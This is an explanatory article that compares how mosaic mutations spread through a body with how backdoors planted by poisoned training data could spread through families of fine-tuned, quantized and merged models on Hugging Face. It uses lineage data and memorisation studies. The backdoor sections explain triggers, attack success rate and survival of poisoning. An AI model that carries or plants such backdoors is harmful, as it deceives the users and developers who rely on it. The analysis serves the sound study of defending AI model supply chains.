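# Does a flaw that enters an AI model's lineage early reach more of the models derived from it?

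## How mutations spread in a body, and how models descend from one another

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, which a developer adjusts through training until the model's output is useful. Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so many developers start with one that another organisation has trained and released, and adapt it to their own purpose. Other people may then build on the adapted model in the same way, producing families of models with parents, children and more distant descendants. A defect in the founding model, such as a behaviour that an attacker planted through its training data, may pass to all of these descendants, some of them or none.

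Geneticists understand a similar problem well. An animal's body grows from one fertilised egg by repeated cell division, and each cell copies its DNA before it divides. DNA holds the genetic instructions in a sequence of chemical letters. A copying error that the cell fails to correct permanently changes this sequence. The change is called a mutation, and all the cells descended from that cell inherit it. A *germline mutation* is present in the egg or sperm, and so in every cell of the resulting body. A *mosaic mutation* arises in a cell after fertilisation, and only that cell's descendants inherit it. The body then contains genetically different cells, which *New insights into the generation and role of de novo mutations* (Acuna-Hidalgo, Veltman and Hoischen, 2016) describes as normal in humans.

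A mosaic mutation that arises early usually ends up in more of the body than one that arises late. By the same reasoning, we would expect a flaw that enters a family of AI models early to reach more of its members. The more closely making a model resembles cell division, the more we can trust this prediction.

### The arithmetic of cell division

In an idealised embryo, all cells divide at the same moment and leave equal numbers of descendants. There are two cells after the first division, four after the second and 2^k after division k. If a mutation arises in one of the daughter cells at division k, one cell in 2^k has it. That cell multiplies at the same rate as its neighbours, so its descendants' share of the body stays at 1/2^k.

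Laboratories usually measure altered DNA rather than count mutated cells. They extract DNA from a blood or tissue sample, read many fragments that cover the same position, and calculate what fraction have the altered letter. Most chromosomes come in two copies, and a new mutation changes only one, so the fraction of altered DNA is half the fraction of mutated cells, or 1/2^(k+1).

| Where the mutation arises | Share of cells | Share of DNA read |
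|---|---|---|
| In the egg or sperm | 100% | 50% |
| Division 1 | 1/2, or 50% | 1/4, or 25% |
| Division 3 | 1/8, or 12.5% | 1/16, or 6.25% |
| Division 10 | 1/1,024, or about 0.1% | 1/2,048, or about 0.05% |

A delay of seven divisions, from the third to the tenth, cuts the mutation's reach by a factor of 128.

Often nobody knows at which division a mutation arose. *Distinguishing genetically between the germlines of male monozygotic twins* (Krawczak, Budowle and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem for court cases in which either of two identical twins could be the source of a sperm sample or the father of a child. The paper gives the expected DNA fraction of a mutation from an unknown point in the first m divisions as m/(2^(m+2) − 4). This formula follows if the mutation is equally likely to have arisen in any cell born during those divisions. Division k produces 2^k cells, and a mutation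 arising in any one of them would lead to a DNA fraction of 1/2^(k+1), so each division adds one half to the sum of the fractions. Dividing the sum for m divisions, m/2, by the number of cells, 2^(m+1) − 2, gives the formula. For m = 5.5, the average number of divisions that Krawczak and colleagues estimate before a twin embryo splits, the expected fraction is 3.1%.

An early mutation reaches more cells than a late one, but there are fewer early cells in which a mutation can occur. Slightly more than half of the candidate cells in the derivation belong to the last division, so a mutation picked at random is probably late and present in few cells. The halving rule describes how far a given error spreads and doesn't imply that most errors are early.

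Error rates also vary between cell divisions. Lindsay, Rahbari and colleagues (2019), in *Similarities and differences in patterns of germline mutation between mice and humans*, followed new mutations through large mouse families and compared them with those in three human families. In both species, the mutation rate per division was highest at the first division that contributes to the embryo. Mutations from the earliest divisions made up 24% of all new mutations observed in mice and 4% in humans. A possible reason, according to Acuna-Hidalgo and colleagues, is that a very young embryo still runs on proteins left over from the egg and may be short of those that copy and repair DNA.

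### Mosaic mutations in human families

One large collection of such mutations in humans comes from family trios (a child and both parents). A mosaic mutation in a parent sometimes gets into an egg or sperm. The child then has it in every cell, in about half of the copies of that stretch of DNA, while the parent's blood shows only a trace. Standard genetic analysis tends to miss these cases because the trace is too faint to count as a variant in the parent, but strong enough to keep the child's variant from counting as new.

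In *Landscape of parental postzygotic mutations across >11,000 rare disease trios*, Garcia-Salinas, Andrews and colleagues (2026) looked for the traces in 12,015 British trios. They started with 5.7 million positions where a child seemed to have a variant that neither parent had, and kept those where a few of one parent's DNA fragments did show the variant. They then filtered out sequencing errors and common inherited variants. Of roughly 2.6 million candidates, 1,015 remained. The DNA fractions of these mutations in the parents' blood form a single peak centred on 0.05. The halving rule gives 0.0625 for the third division and 0.031 for the fourth, so the peak is consistent with an origin at about the third.

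The peak at the third division is weak evidence that most such mutations happen then, because the method misses many earlier and later ones. At the usual sequencing depth of about 30 fragments per position, it loses mutations with a DNA fraction below about 0.02, which corresponds roughly to the fifth division. The software also misclassifies some mosaic mutations as ordinary inherited ones, and does so more often as the fraction rises, at least 5% of the time from 0.14 and half the time at 0.17. It would therefore miss most first-division mutations, which typically have a fraction of 0.25. Garcia-Salinas and colleagues accept that these limits help to shape the peak. They found 0.046 mutations per parent, against 1.15 to 6.4 in smaller studies that used deeper sequencing or more relatives. The trios do confirm that mosaic mutations exist at the fractions the arithmetic allows and that parents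 pass them on.

The mouse families are a more direct test because each had dozens of offspring. Lindsay and colleagues found 26 mutations that arose in the parent mice's earliest cell divisions, 21 of which reached at least one pup. The larger a mutation's DNA fraction in the parent's tissues, the larger the share of pups that inherited it, with a correlation of 0.71. For 55 mutations that arose somewhat later in embryonic life, the correlation between levels in the body and in the germline was only 0.40. Mutations that spread further in the parent therefore tend to reach more offspring, but the relationship is loose.

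### Where the halving rule fails inside a body

Part of the looseness comes from the first two cells of the embryo, which often contribute unequally to the body. Jang, Tomasini and colleagues (2024), in *Transgenerational transmission of post-zygotic mutations suggests symmetric contribution of first two blastomeres*, studied a healthy woman whose cell lineages the group had already traced back to what was probably the first division. One of the two original cells had produced about 90% of her blood and the other about 10%. A first-division mutation would therefore be in about 90% or 10% of her blood cells, rather than the 50% the formula gives. A mutation in 10% of cells has a DNA fraction of 0.05, the centre of the peak in the British trios. We can't tell from the fraction alone whether such a mutation arose at the third division of an evenly growing embryo or the first division of an uneven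 one.

Such imbalance is common. *Reconstructing developmental lineages* (Sajjad and Kwon, 2026) reviews evidence of it in humans, mice and pigs. It is not universal, though. *Mutation accumulation and developmental lineages*, a study of human fetuses, reports a clear imbalance in the skin of two fetuses and none in two others. Cell size may contribute. *Blastomere size in the human 2-cell embryo predicts the division order* (Zernicki-Glover, Stanislawska and colleagues, 2024) reports from time-lapse films that the larger of the first two cells divides first, and earlier work had shown that the first cell to divide supplies more of the future body. Chance probably contributes too, because only a few cells move to the inside of the embryo, where the body forms, while many of the others form the placenta.

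The imbalance also differs from organ to organ. *Integrated map of somatic mosaicism across human tissues in 25 individuals* (Gordenin, Sauty and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the early cell lineages of a man who died at 59. One early lineage supplied about 91% of the cells in his cerebellum, but the two lineages had nearly equal shares in his testis and in part of his colon. Jang and colleagues found the same evenness in the cells that produce offspring. The two daughters of the woman they studied each descended from a different one of the two original cells. In a set of large Icelandic families, parents whose blood came mostly from one lineage passed on the two lineages about equally often. Data from 1,934 other families rule out a germline with the same imbalance as the blood. They fit an even split well, but they also fit a split that varies at random from person to person.

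Selection is a second source of error in the rule. Most mutations don't affect how fast a cell multiplies, but a few speed it up, so a late mutation can end up in more cells than an early one. Faienza, Margaria and Franco (2025), in *Reconstructing the lifelong history of cells and tissues via somatic mutation analysis*, warn that a mutation with a high DNA fraction may have arisen early or spread later through this faster growth. In young adults, each family of blood-forming cells makes up less than 1% of the total. In one study they review, some families had expanded in every person over 70, and the largest made up as much as 30% of the total.

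The same thing happens in the testes, where some mutations give a sperm-producing stem cell a growth advantage but cause serious disease in the child who inherits them. Because of that advantage, when such a mutation arises is a poor guide to how far it spreads. Acuna-Hidalgo and colleagues call these mutations "selfish" and report that the resulting disorders, which include achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, can be up to a thousand times as frequent as expected from the ordinary mutation rate.

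Finally, a fraction measured in one tissue may be a bad guide to the rest of the body. Gordenin and colleagues found a mutation in one donor that was present in tissues from all three of the embryo's basic layers, and in developing sperm at DNA fractions of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. In another donor they found a mutation at a fraction of 0.057 in skeletal muscle and nowhere else. The local fractions are similar, but the range of tissues shows that the first mutation almost certainly dates from the early embryo and the second probably arose after muscle had become a separate line. Muyas, Zapata and colleagues (2020), in *The rate and spectrum of mosaic mutations during embryogenesis*, used the range of tissues to date mutations in 49 tissues from 570 people. They classed a mutation as early if it appeared on both sides of the first division among embryonic tissues, as middle if it appeared in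 several related tissues on one side, and as late if it appeared in a single organ. Testing blood alone is not enough to find the early mutations, because on average a third of those that Gordenin and colleagues identified were undetectable there.

### Early or late, inside or outside the germline

The phrase "germline versus mosaic" mixes up when a mutation arose with where it arose. A mutation can arise before fertilisation or at any time after it. Where it arose matters separately, because only some cells have descendants that become eggs or sperm.

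*Parental germline mosaicism in genome-wide phased de novo variants* (Lecoquierre, Drouot and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the human germline separates from the rest of the body at about day 17 of embryonic life, after 10 to 15 cell divisions, when 20 to 40 cells become the founders of all later eggs or sperm. A mutation that arises before then can end up in both the germline and the rest of the body. After the separation, a mutation in a future liver cell can spread through the liver but cannot reach a child. A mutation in one of the founder cells can reach a child but will be absent from the parent's liver. This is called a *gonadal mutation*, a mosaic mutation that exists only in the ovaries or testes and the eggs or sperm they produce.

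A gonadal mutation arises late in the parent's development and is present in few of the parent's cells, and a blood test does not detect it. If one of the 20 to 40 founder cells has the mutation, and all of them multiply equally, then 2.5% to 5% of the germ cells will have it. Each sperm receives only one chromosome of each pair, so about half of the sperm from a mutated cell carry the mutation, or 1.25% to 2.5% of all sperm. If one of these fertilises an egg, the mutation will be in every cell of the child, where it is called a germline mutation.

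Lecoquierre and colleagues measured how often this happens. In five families they tested 334 mutations that appeared to be new in a child, and read the relevant positions thousands of times in the parents' blood and the fathers' sperm. Twenty of the mutations were mosaic in a parent. Thirteen of those were visible in blood, and seven were in sperm only, at fractions from 0.24% to 9.5%. Doctors commonly tell parents that the risk of a second child having the same mutation is about 1%, but that is an average over very unequal cases. Of 244 mutations that came from the father, 13 were in more than 1% of his sperm, while 230 showed no sign of mosaicism and carried almost no risk of recurrence.

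Most of those 230 mutations probably arose very late, in the adult testis, where millions of stem cells are dividing and each produces a negligible share of the sperm. By the halving rule, very few of the father's cells carry any given one of these mutations, but the one child who inherits it carries it throughout the body.

In one of the British trios, a healthy parent had a change in *WT1*, a gene involved in kidney development, in 2 of 60 DNA fragments. The child had the change throughout the body, along with abnormalities of the kidneys and urinary tract, and the family's clinician judged the finding worth reporting. A mutation in a small share of a parent's cells can be present throughout a child's body if the egg or sperm that formed the child carried it.

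### How one model becomes another

A model is made up of numbers called its *weights*. A language model turns text into numbers, repeatedly multiplies them by the weights and adds the results, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Current models have billions of weights, stored in ordinary computer files that anyone with access can copy exactly.

Developers usually produce the weights in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes a huge amount of text, predicting each piece from what came before. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The result is a *base model*, from which other models can be made. It continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations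 and on ratings of its answers by people or other programs.

A *derived model* is one made from an existing model. The most familiar way to make one is *fine-tuning*, which means training the existing model further on a smaller body of data, such as medical questions or a company's own documents. If the parent's weights are W, the child's weights are W + ΔW, where ΔW is the total change from the new training. The child starts with everything the parent had, including its flaws, and loses a flaw only if ΔW happens to disturb the weights the flaw depends on.

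*Quantization* makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. Storing a weight in 4 bits of memory instead of 16 reduces the number of values it can have from 65,536 to 16. For a model with 70 billion weights, this cuts the file from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. Quantization requires no new training, though some methods use a little data to choose the rounding.

An *adapter* leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The common design replaces the full ΔW with the product of two thin tables of numbers. A square table of weights with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of width 8 have 65,536 in total, less than 0.5% as many. People often publish the adapter by itself, so a user has to load it on top of the right base model, and the full base model is present whenever the adapter runs.

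*Distillation* copies behaviour instead of weights. A "teacher" model produces outputs, and the developer trains a "student" to reproduce them. The student may be much smaller than the teacher and have a different internal design. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones that share a base. The simplest form averages them, as in 0.5 × W₁ + 0.5 × W₂, and needs no training.

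To study inheritance among models, researchers most often use a flaw called a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing may miss it. The standard measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. To see whether a backdoor lasts, experimenters often give the model *clean training*, further training on data that contains no poisoned examples, and then measure the rate again.

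A model can inherit a flaw partially, whereas a given letter of DNA on a given chromosome is either altered or not. A backdoor that succeeds 98% of the time in the parent may succeed only 40% of the time in the child, and whoever counts affected models must decide whether 40% is enough. The *transmission rate*, the probability that a child model still has its parent's flaw, depends on the threshold they choose.

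A *lineage* is the record of which models came from which, drawn as a graph from parents to children. Two places in it matter for the spread of a flaw. The flaw enters at the *insertion point*, which is a particular model at a particular moment in its training. A *branch point* is a released model from which people make two or more others. The flaw's *reach* is the number of derived models that end up with it.

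With these terms, the two contrasts from biology can be applied to models. In an embryo, every cell division is also a branching, so the number of divisions measures both how late a mutation arises and how much reach it has lost. Training steps can't be counted the same way, because a developer may update a model's weights hundreds of thousands of times before releasing it, and all its descendants start from the released version. Poison from the first day of pretraining and poison from the last day both enter before the same branch point. If both flaws are still present at release, the same descendants are exposed to them. A flaw's position relative to the branch points therefore corresponds to the number of divisions in an embryo.

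Where a flaw enters also matters in models, as it does in a body. A company may fine-tune a model for its own staff and never release it, and a flaw that enters there has no descendants to reach, like a mutation in the liver. Another fine-tuned model, several generations down from its base, may become a popular starting point for other developers. A flaw that enters there arises late but can still reach many descendants, much like a mutation in the gonads. In real families of models, a few parents have most of the children.

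### What the rule assumes

The rule that an earlier flaw reaches more descendants depends on four assumptions, which hold almost perfectly for cell division but only partly for developing AI models.

The rule assumes that each member of the family has one parent. Every cell in a body comes from a single earlier cell, so the lineage is a tree and a mutation can reach a given cell by only one path. Conception is an exception. A child receives one chromosome of each pair from each parent, so a mutation on one copy has an even chance of not being passed on. Jang and colleagues saw this in the two daughters they studied. One had 2 of the 5 early mutations in the maternal cell line she came from, and the other had 7 of 12. A fine-tuned or quantized model also has one parent, but a merged model has two or more, and averaging them may weaken a flaw that only one of them has.

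Copying must also be faithful. *Reconstruction of cell diversity and cell lineages from somatic mutations* gives the best-supported range for new errors as about 1 to 8 single-letter changes per genome at each cell division, or at most about three per billion letters. A division is therefore very unlikely to reverse a particular mutation, and the transmission rate from cell to cell is effectively one. Copying a file of weights is even more exact, but nobody makes a derived model by copying alone. Fine-tuning can shift every weight and quantization rounds nearly all of them, and a learned behaviour generally depends on many weights at once. The transmission rate for models therefore has to be measured separately for each method of derivation and each flaw.

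A further assumption is that nothing passes from one branch to another. A mutation in a muscle cell does not spread to a nerve cell, and the same mutation seldom arises twice. Krawczak and colleagues estimate the chance of a repeat at about 2.7 in a billion per DNA letter per cell division, and so trace each shared mutation to a single event. Muyas and colleagues went further and discarded any mutation whose pattern across tissues would have required several separate origins. Neither step would be safe with models, because distillation can carry behaviour to a student that shares no weights with its teacher. Two developers who have never used each other's models may also train on the same poisoned dataset, so that the same flaw enters two models with no common ancestor.

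The last assumption is that nobody repairs the flaw afterwards. Cells repair DNA well, but Acuna-Hidalgo and colleagues explain that damage still present when a cell next copies its DNA can become permanent in one or both daughter cells. Faienza and colleagues describe mutations as irreversible from that point, which is why researchers can use them as a record of a cell's ancestry. A body may lose its mutated cells, but it does not correct them. Developers can retrain a flawed model, or withdraw it and publish a corrected one. An early flaw in a base model that thousands of people examine might therefore last less time than a late flaw in a model that hardly anyone checks.

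## Counting the models that descend from a flawed one

If a developer releases only the finished model, a backdoor learned 10% of the way through training can reach the same derived models as one learned at 90%, provided both are still present at release. The early backdoor has more time to fade before then, so it may be less likely to be in the finished model.

A flaw can reach at most as many models as people derive, directly or over several generations, from the model where it enters. Whether it enters early or late affects this number only if the lineage branches between the two moments.

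Some developers create extra branch points by publishing *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved partway through a training run. If a developer releases a checkpoint from the halfway mark as well as the finished model, poison introduced 10% of the way through training can be in both, while poison introduced at 90% can only be in the finished model. How much this matters depends on how many people build on the checkpoint. Researchers use checkpoints mainly to study training, so most checkpoints probably have few descendants.

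Developers also often release a base model together with a chat model made from it by post-training. If outsiders make 40 models from the base and 100 from the chat model, a flaw from pretraining can reach the chat model and all 140 others, or 141 in total. A flaw from post-training can reach only the 100 made from the chat model. Here the earlier flaw can reach more models, as in an embryo, but how many more depends on which models people choose to build on. Without the 40 models made from the base, the two figures would be 101 and 100.

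### Expected reach

These maximum figures hold only if every step copies the flaw perfectly. In practice a flaw may disappear at any step, so a descendant several steps away is less likely to have it than a direct child. The probability that a given descendant has the flaw is the product of the transmission rates of all the steps on the path that leads to it. The sum of these probabilities over all descendants is the expected reach, the average number of affected models if the same history could run many times.

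If every step has the same transmission rate t, the sum is

expected reach = n₁t + n₂t² + n₃t³ + …

where n₁ is the number of children, n₂ the number of grandchildren, and so on.

In an invented family, model A has three children, B, C and D. B has 60 children, C has 5 and D has none. For each of these four models, the table shows how many other models a flaw would reach if it entered there.

| Where the flaw enters | Reach with perfect copying | Expected reach if t = 0.8 |
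|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 44 |
| B | 60 | 48 |
| C | 5 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

With perfect copying, a flaw in A reaches the most models. With a transmission rate of 0.8, it reaches an expected 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 of A's children and 65 × 0.8² = 41.6 of its grandchildren, for a total of 44. A flaw in B has to be copied only once to reach each of B's 60 children, so it reaches 60 × 0.8 = 48 models on average, more than the flaw in A even though it enters the lineage later.

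A flaw in A can reach eight models that a flaw in B can't: B itself, C, D and C's five children. But it has to survive an extra step to reach the large group of models below B. A flaw in A therefore reaches more models on average only if the transmission rate is above 57/65, or about 0.88.

The average of 44 combines two outcomes. Four times in five, B inherits the flaw from A, and the expected reach is then about 54, which is more than the 48 for a flaw that starts in B. One time in five, B loses the flaw, so none of B's children inherit it, and the expected reach falls to about 5. The flaw that starts in B has the higher average only because it can't be lost between A and B.

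The calculation assumes that a flaw's chance of surviving each step is independent of what happened at earlier steps, which could be wrong in either direction. A flaw that has survived one round of fine-tuning may be unusually durable, and so more likely to survive the next round than the average rate suggests. Or each round may weaken the flaw, so that a backdoor that succeeds 98% of the time in A might succeed 60% of the time in B and almost never in B's children. An experimenter who tested only the first step would then overestimate the flaw's reach.

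Whether siblings are independent of each other affects the range of likely outcomes but not the averages. If all 60 of B's developers use different data, a flaw in B will probably reach between 42 and 54 of their models. If they all fine-tune on the same popular dataset in the same way, their models may all keep the flaw or all lose it. The number of flawed models would then be either 60 or zero, though the average would still be 48.

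The formula also assumes that only one path leads to each descendant, which is untrue of merged models. The 0.8 transmission rate is only an illustration, since real rates have to come from experiments on particular flaws and kinds of training.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Public records can be used to check whether real families look more like A's or B's. Most developers who share models do so on Hugging Face, a website that hosts each model's weights and description. Uploaders can add a tag that names the model's parent. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site and used these tags to connect parents to children.

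The resulting families vary widely in size. The records contain 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child and about 120 million pairs of fine-tuned siblings. A fine-tuned model therefore has about 1,250 such siblings on average, so some parents must have well over a thousand fine-tuned children. FLUX.1-dev, an image-generation model, had the most children across all types of derivation.

Most of the trees are also shallow. Only 40,922 of the fine-tuned models, or 21%, have a recorded grandparent through fine-tuning, and 10,965, or 6%, have a great-grandparent. The other 79% are direct children of the model at the top of their tree, so a flaw that starts there has to be passed on only once to reach them. If every founding model had a flaw with a transmission rate of 0.8, roughly three-quarters of all the fine-tuned models would inherit it, not far below the 80% expected if all of them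 were direct children.

This shallowness favours the early flaw. A late flaw can reach more models only if it enters a derived model that has a large share of the family's descendants, as B does, and such models are the exception in these records. The true trees may be deeper than the recorded ones, because someone who fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model but tags only the original base makes a grandchild look like a child. Even in the records, a number of models are nearly 40 generations from the top. A flaw would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of surviving 40 generations at a transmission rate of 0.8 per step, and about a two in three chance at 0.99.

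One of the families that Laufer and colleagues describe does resemble the invented tree. It starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members across five generations. The base model has 18 children, 5 of them fine-tuned models and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, and one has far more descendants than the other.

All 128 remaining members of the Granite family therefore descend from those two models. A flaw in the base could reach 146 models. At least one of the two must have 64 or more descendants, so a flaw in that model could reach at least 64 others. A flaw in any of the other 16 models in the same generation would go no further, because they have no descendants. If the transmission rate were 0.8 at every step, a flaw in the base would reach at most about 96 models on average (18 × 0.8 + 128 × 0.64). The actual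 average would be somewhat lower because some of the 128 are more than two steps from the base.

The quantized copies are typical in having no children. Laufer and colleagues report that quantized models and adapters are far less likely than fine-tuned models to have descendants. People usually quantize a model to run it on cheaper hardware, and they have little reason to train the result further. Adapters and quantized models are nonetheless common. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) maps a network of 685,139 models, including 270,177 adapters and 124,908 quantized models. Together these make up more than half of the network, and a new flaw in one of them would probably have no descendants to reach.

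That network has almost exactly one parent-child link per model, so the average model has about one child. But most models have few or no children, and a small minority have a great many. Among models with at least five children, the number of models with a given number of children falls roughly as a *power law* with an exponent of 1.92. Each doubling in the number of children, such as from 100 to 200, therefore makes such models only about four times rarer. With an exponent this low, the few largest families dominate the average, which can jump whenever a new large family appears.

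A flaw in a randomly chosen model will therefore usually affect only that model. Similarly, a randomly chosen mutation in the body probably arose late and is present in few cells, but the reason is different. Cells that form at the same division in an embryo have roughly similar numbers of descendants, and most of the cells in which a mutation could arise form late. Models released on the same day can have no descendants or thousands, depending on what other developers find useful.

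### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues also studied how similar related models are by comparing the text that accompanies them on Hugging Face. This text includes *metadata*, a structured list of properties such as the licence, the languages the model handles and the task it performs. About two-thirds of the models also have a *model card*, a free-form description. They did not compare the models' weights or test any model for flaws.

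To compare two models, the researchers counted the terms in each one's text, weighted rare terms more heavily, and calculated how similar the weighted counts were. As a check, they repeated the comparison with two other similarity measures and with both kinds of text. Models from the same family were consistently more similar than models paired at random. On average, two children of the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent.

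Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If two children each pick up ten random changes, each will differ from the parent in ten places and from the other child in about twenty. Sister cells in an embryo follow this pattern. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, many of them must have changed in the same way.

Derived models tend to list fewer languages than their parents and to shift towards English. Their cards are about half as long as their parents' on average, and around 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The licence differs from the parent's in 15% of cases, usually becoming more permissive, even where the parent's licence may not allow this.

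None of these figures measures how often flaws pass from a model to its descendants, so the 15% figure doesn't imply that 85% of backdoors survive. An uploader can change a licence without changing any weights, and fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model whose description stays the same.

The finding that siblings have similar descriptions raises doubt about treating them as independent. Developers who start from the same parent may also tend to use the same tools and similar data, which would help explain the similarity. If so, their models may also keep or lose the same flaw together. The expected number of models the flaw reaches would stay the same, but it would be more likely to reach very many or very few.

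### How much of the field builds on a few bases

In recent years, Qwen, a series of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has become the main starting point for new models. Qwen models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the weights. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the derived models that name one of them as a parent. It excluded derived models with five or fewer downloads and copies that had only been converted to another file format. Qwen's share of new derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share of Meta, the American company behind the Llama models, peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

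The age of a base model is therefore a poor guide to how many descendants it will have. A flaw in an early Llama model had more time to spread than one in a later Qwen model, but most developers had moved to Qwen by the time the number of derived models was growing fastest. Being early can still help a model gain descendants. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* lists BERT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, among the widely reused bases in the largest connected part of its network.

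Estimates of the number of Qwen descendants vary widely. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, which gave Alibaba more derived models than Google and Meta combined. Including every model with a Qwen tag raised the count to more than 200,000. By August the narrower count had reached 151,448, according to a later Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), puts the figure at more than 170,000 by the end of November. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own figure was over 300,000. The number did grow from March to November, but much of the gap between the lowest and highest figures comes from what each organisation includes.

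Even the lowest of these numbers overstates how many models a flaw in a single Qwen model could reach. Alibaba told Fortune that it had released more than 460 open models. Developers often publish each size of a model as a separate base, so Laufer and colleagues count the sizes as separate families, although they accept that models may be related in ways the records don't show. A flaw found only in the weights of one size cannot reach models made from another. To affect most of the 170,000, a flaw would have to come from something the Qwen models share, such as a poisoned dataset or a common teacher in distillation.

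Use is concentrated within the family too. Lambert and Brand found that six small models, out of the 66 models in the Qwen3 generation, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, slightly more than the combined total for six competing organisations, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Across the whole of Hugging Face, the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads in the March count. Downloads are an imperfect measure of influence, because automated software tests fetch the same small models repeatedly, and a company may download a model once and use it for years.

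Popular models made by intermediaries are the closest real equivalent of B. Unsloth, a community account, republishes other organisations' models in quantized form or in versions ready for fine-tuning. In the August figures that Constellation Research quotes, it was the third-largest source of derived models, after Qwen and Google. Many of its releases are copies of Qwen. A flaw that entered while an intermediary like this prepared a popular release would be absent from the original base but could reach everyone who builds on the republished version.

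Such intermediaries have become more important. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied weekly downloads on Hugging Face from 2020 to 2025. Drawing on that work, Hugging Face reports that developers with no institutional affiliation accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them adapt and redistribute larger organisations' models.

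### Descendants outside the public record

Companies also make derived models that they never upload anywhere. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its first finding is that these models are already widely used across the US economy but that much of this use is hard to track. In the foreword, the committee chairmen point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

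IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) recounts the report's examples from a few companies. The rental platform Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model that was part of a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so these uses would not appear in sales figures either.

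These examples show that the public family trees omit some heavily used models, but not how many. The chairmen, both Republicans, are also arguing for a national effort to build American alternatives, and they are mainly concerned with the models' country of origin. Dependence on a common base increases the number of models that would be exposed if the base had a flaw, but it isn't evidence that the base has one.

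A private model of this kind usually has a place in the lineage like D's. It adds one to the number of models that a flaw in its base could reach, but it has no outside descendants. A flaw that first enters in the private model therefore has a reach of zero, counted in derived models, but it can still affect many people. If the customised model answers tens of thousands of customers a day, the flaw could do more harm than one that passes to a hundred models nobody uses.

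## When during a training run the flaw is learned

The timing of a flaw within a training run doesn't change which models descend from the released model, but it may change how strong the flaw is at release.

A flaw learned early in a training run could end up stronger or weaker than one learned late. Training adjusts weights that earlier data has already shaped, so what the model learns later could come to depend on the flaw, and removing the flaw would then disrupt much of that later learning. But more clean training follows an early flaw than a late one, and each further update may undo a little of it.

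The balance depends partly on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In the simplest form of training, each update subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the weight. The gradient gives the direction and steepness in which the error grows. Developers usually raise the rate briefly at the start and lower it over the rest of the run. If it falls in a straight line to zero, the first tenth of the run accounts for 19% of the sum of all the learning rates and the last tenth for only 1%. Early poison can then move the weights further than the same poison at the end, but the clean data that comes right after it can also move them further. Late poison changes the weights less, but little training remains to undo the change.

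### What later training erases

Models forget much of their training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and ran ten small experiments during that run. One experiment tracked the probability the model assigned to three batches of text. The probability jumped just after the model trained on a batch, and then much of the gain disappeared. Another experiment added the answers to test questions to the training data. Answers that appeared 4 times raised the model's score by about one percentage point at the end of training, and answers that appeared 144 times raised it by 19. Bordt and Pawelczyk also added faint statistical watermarks to some of the data, and watermarks added later were easier to detect in the finished model.

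In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) compared early and late exposure by training six models, each with a billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. During only one half or one quarter of each run, they inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, some of them up to 256 times. The model that saw these texts in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training. The model that saw them in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw them spread over the whole run. They therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training, where the model is likely to forget it.

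The advantage of late data is not perfectly steady. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, and that they gradually forget earlier data unless they see it again.

Some early lessons nevertheless last. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer an explanation based on the direction of later updates. They split the effect of an update on the model's error for a given text into three factors:

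change in error = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the error on that text changes when the weights change. Alignment is 1 when the update points in the direction that most improves the model's prediction of the text, 0 when it has no effect on the prediction, and −1 when it points in the direction that most worsens it. A large update can therefore leave the prediction of a text learned earlier almost unchanged if alignment is near zero.

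Eichin and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open research models whose makers published many checkpoints. For memorised texts that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other data had a negative alignment from about step 256 of 143,000 until the end. Other data was constantly overwriting these texts, and the model seems to have retained them only because they kept recurring. For memorised texts that occurred five times or fewer, the alignment averaged around zero, so later training mostly had little effect on them.

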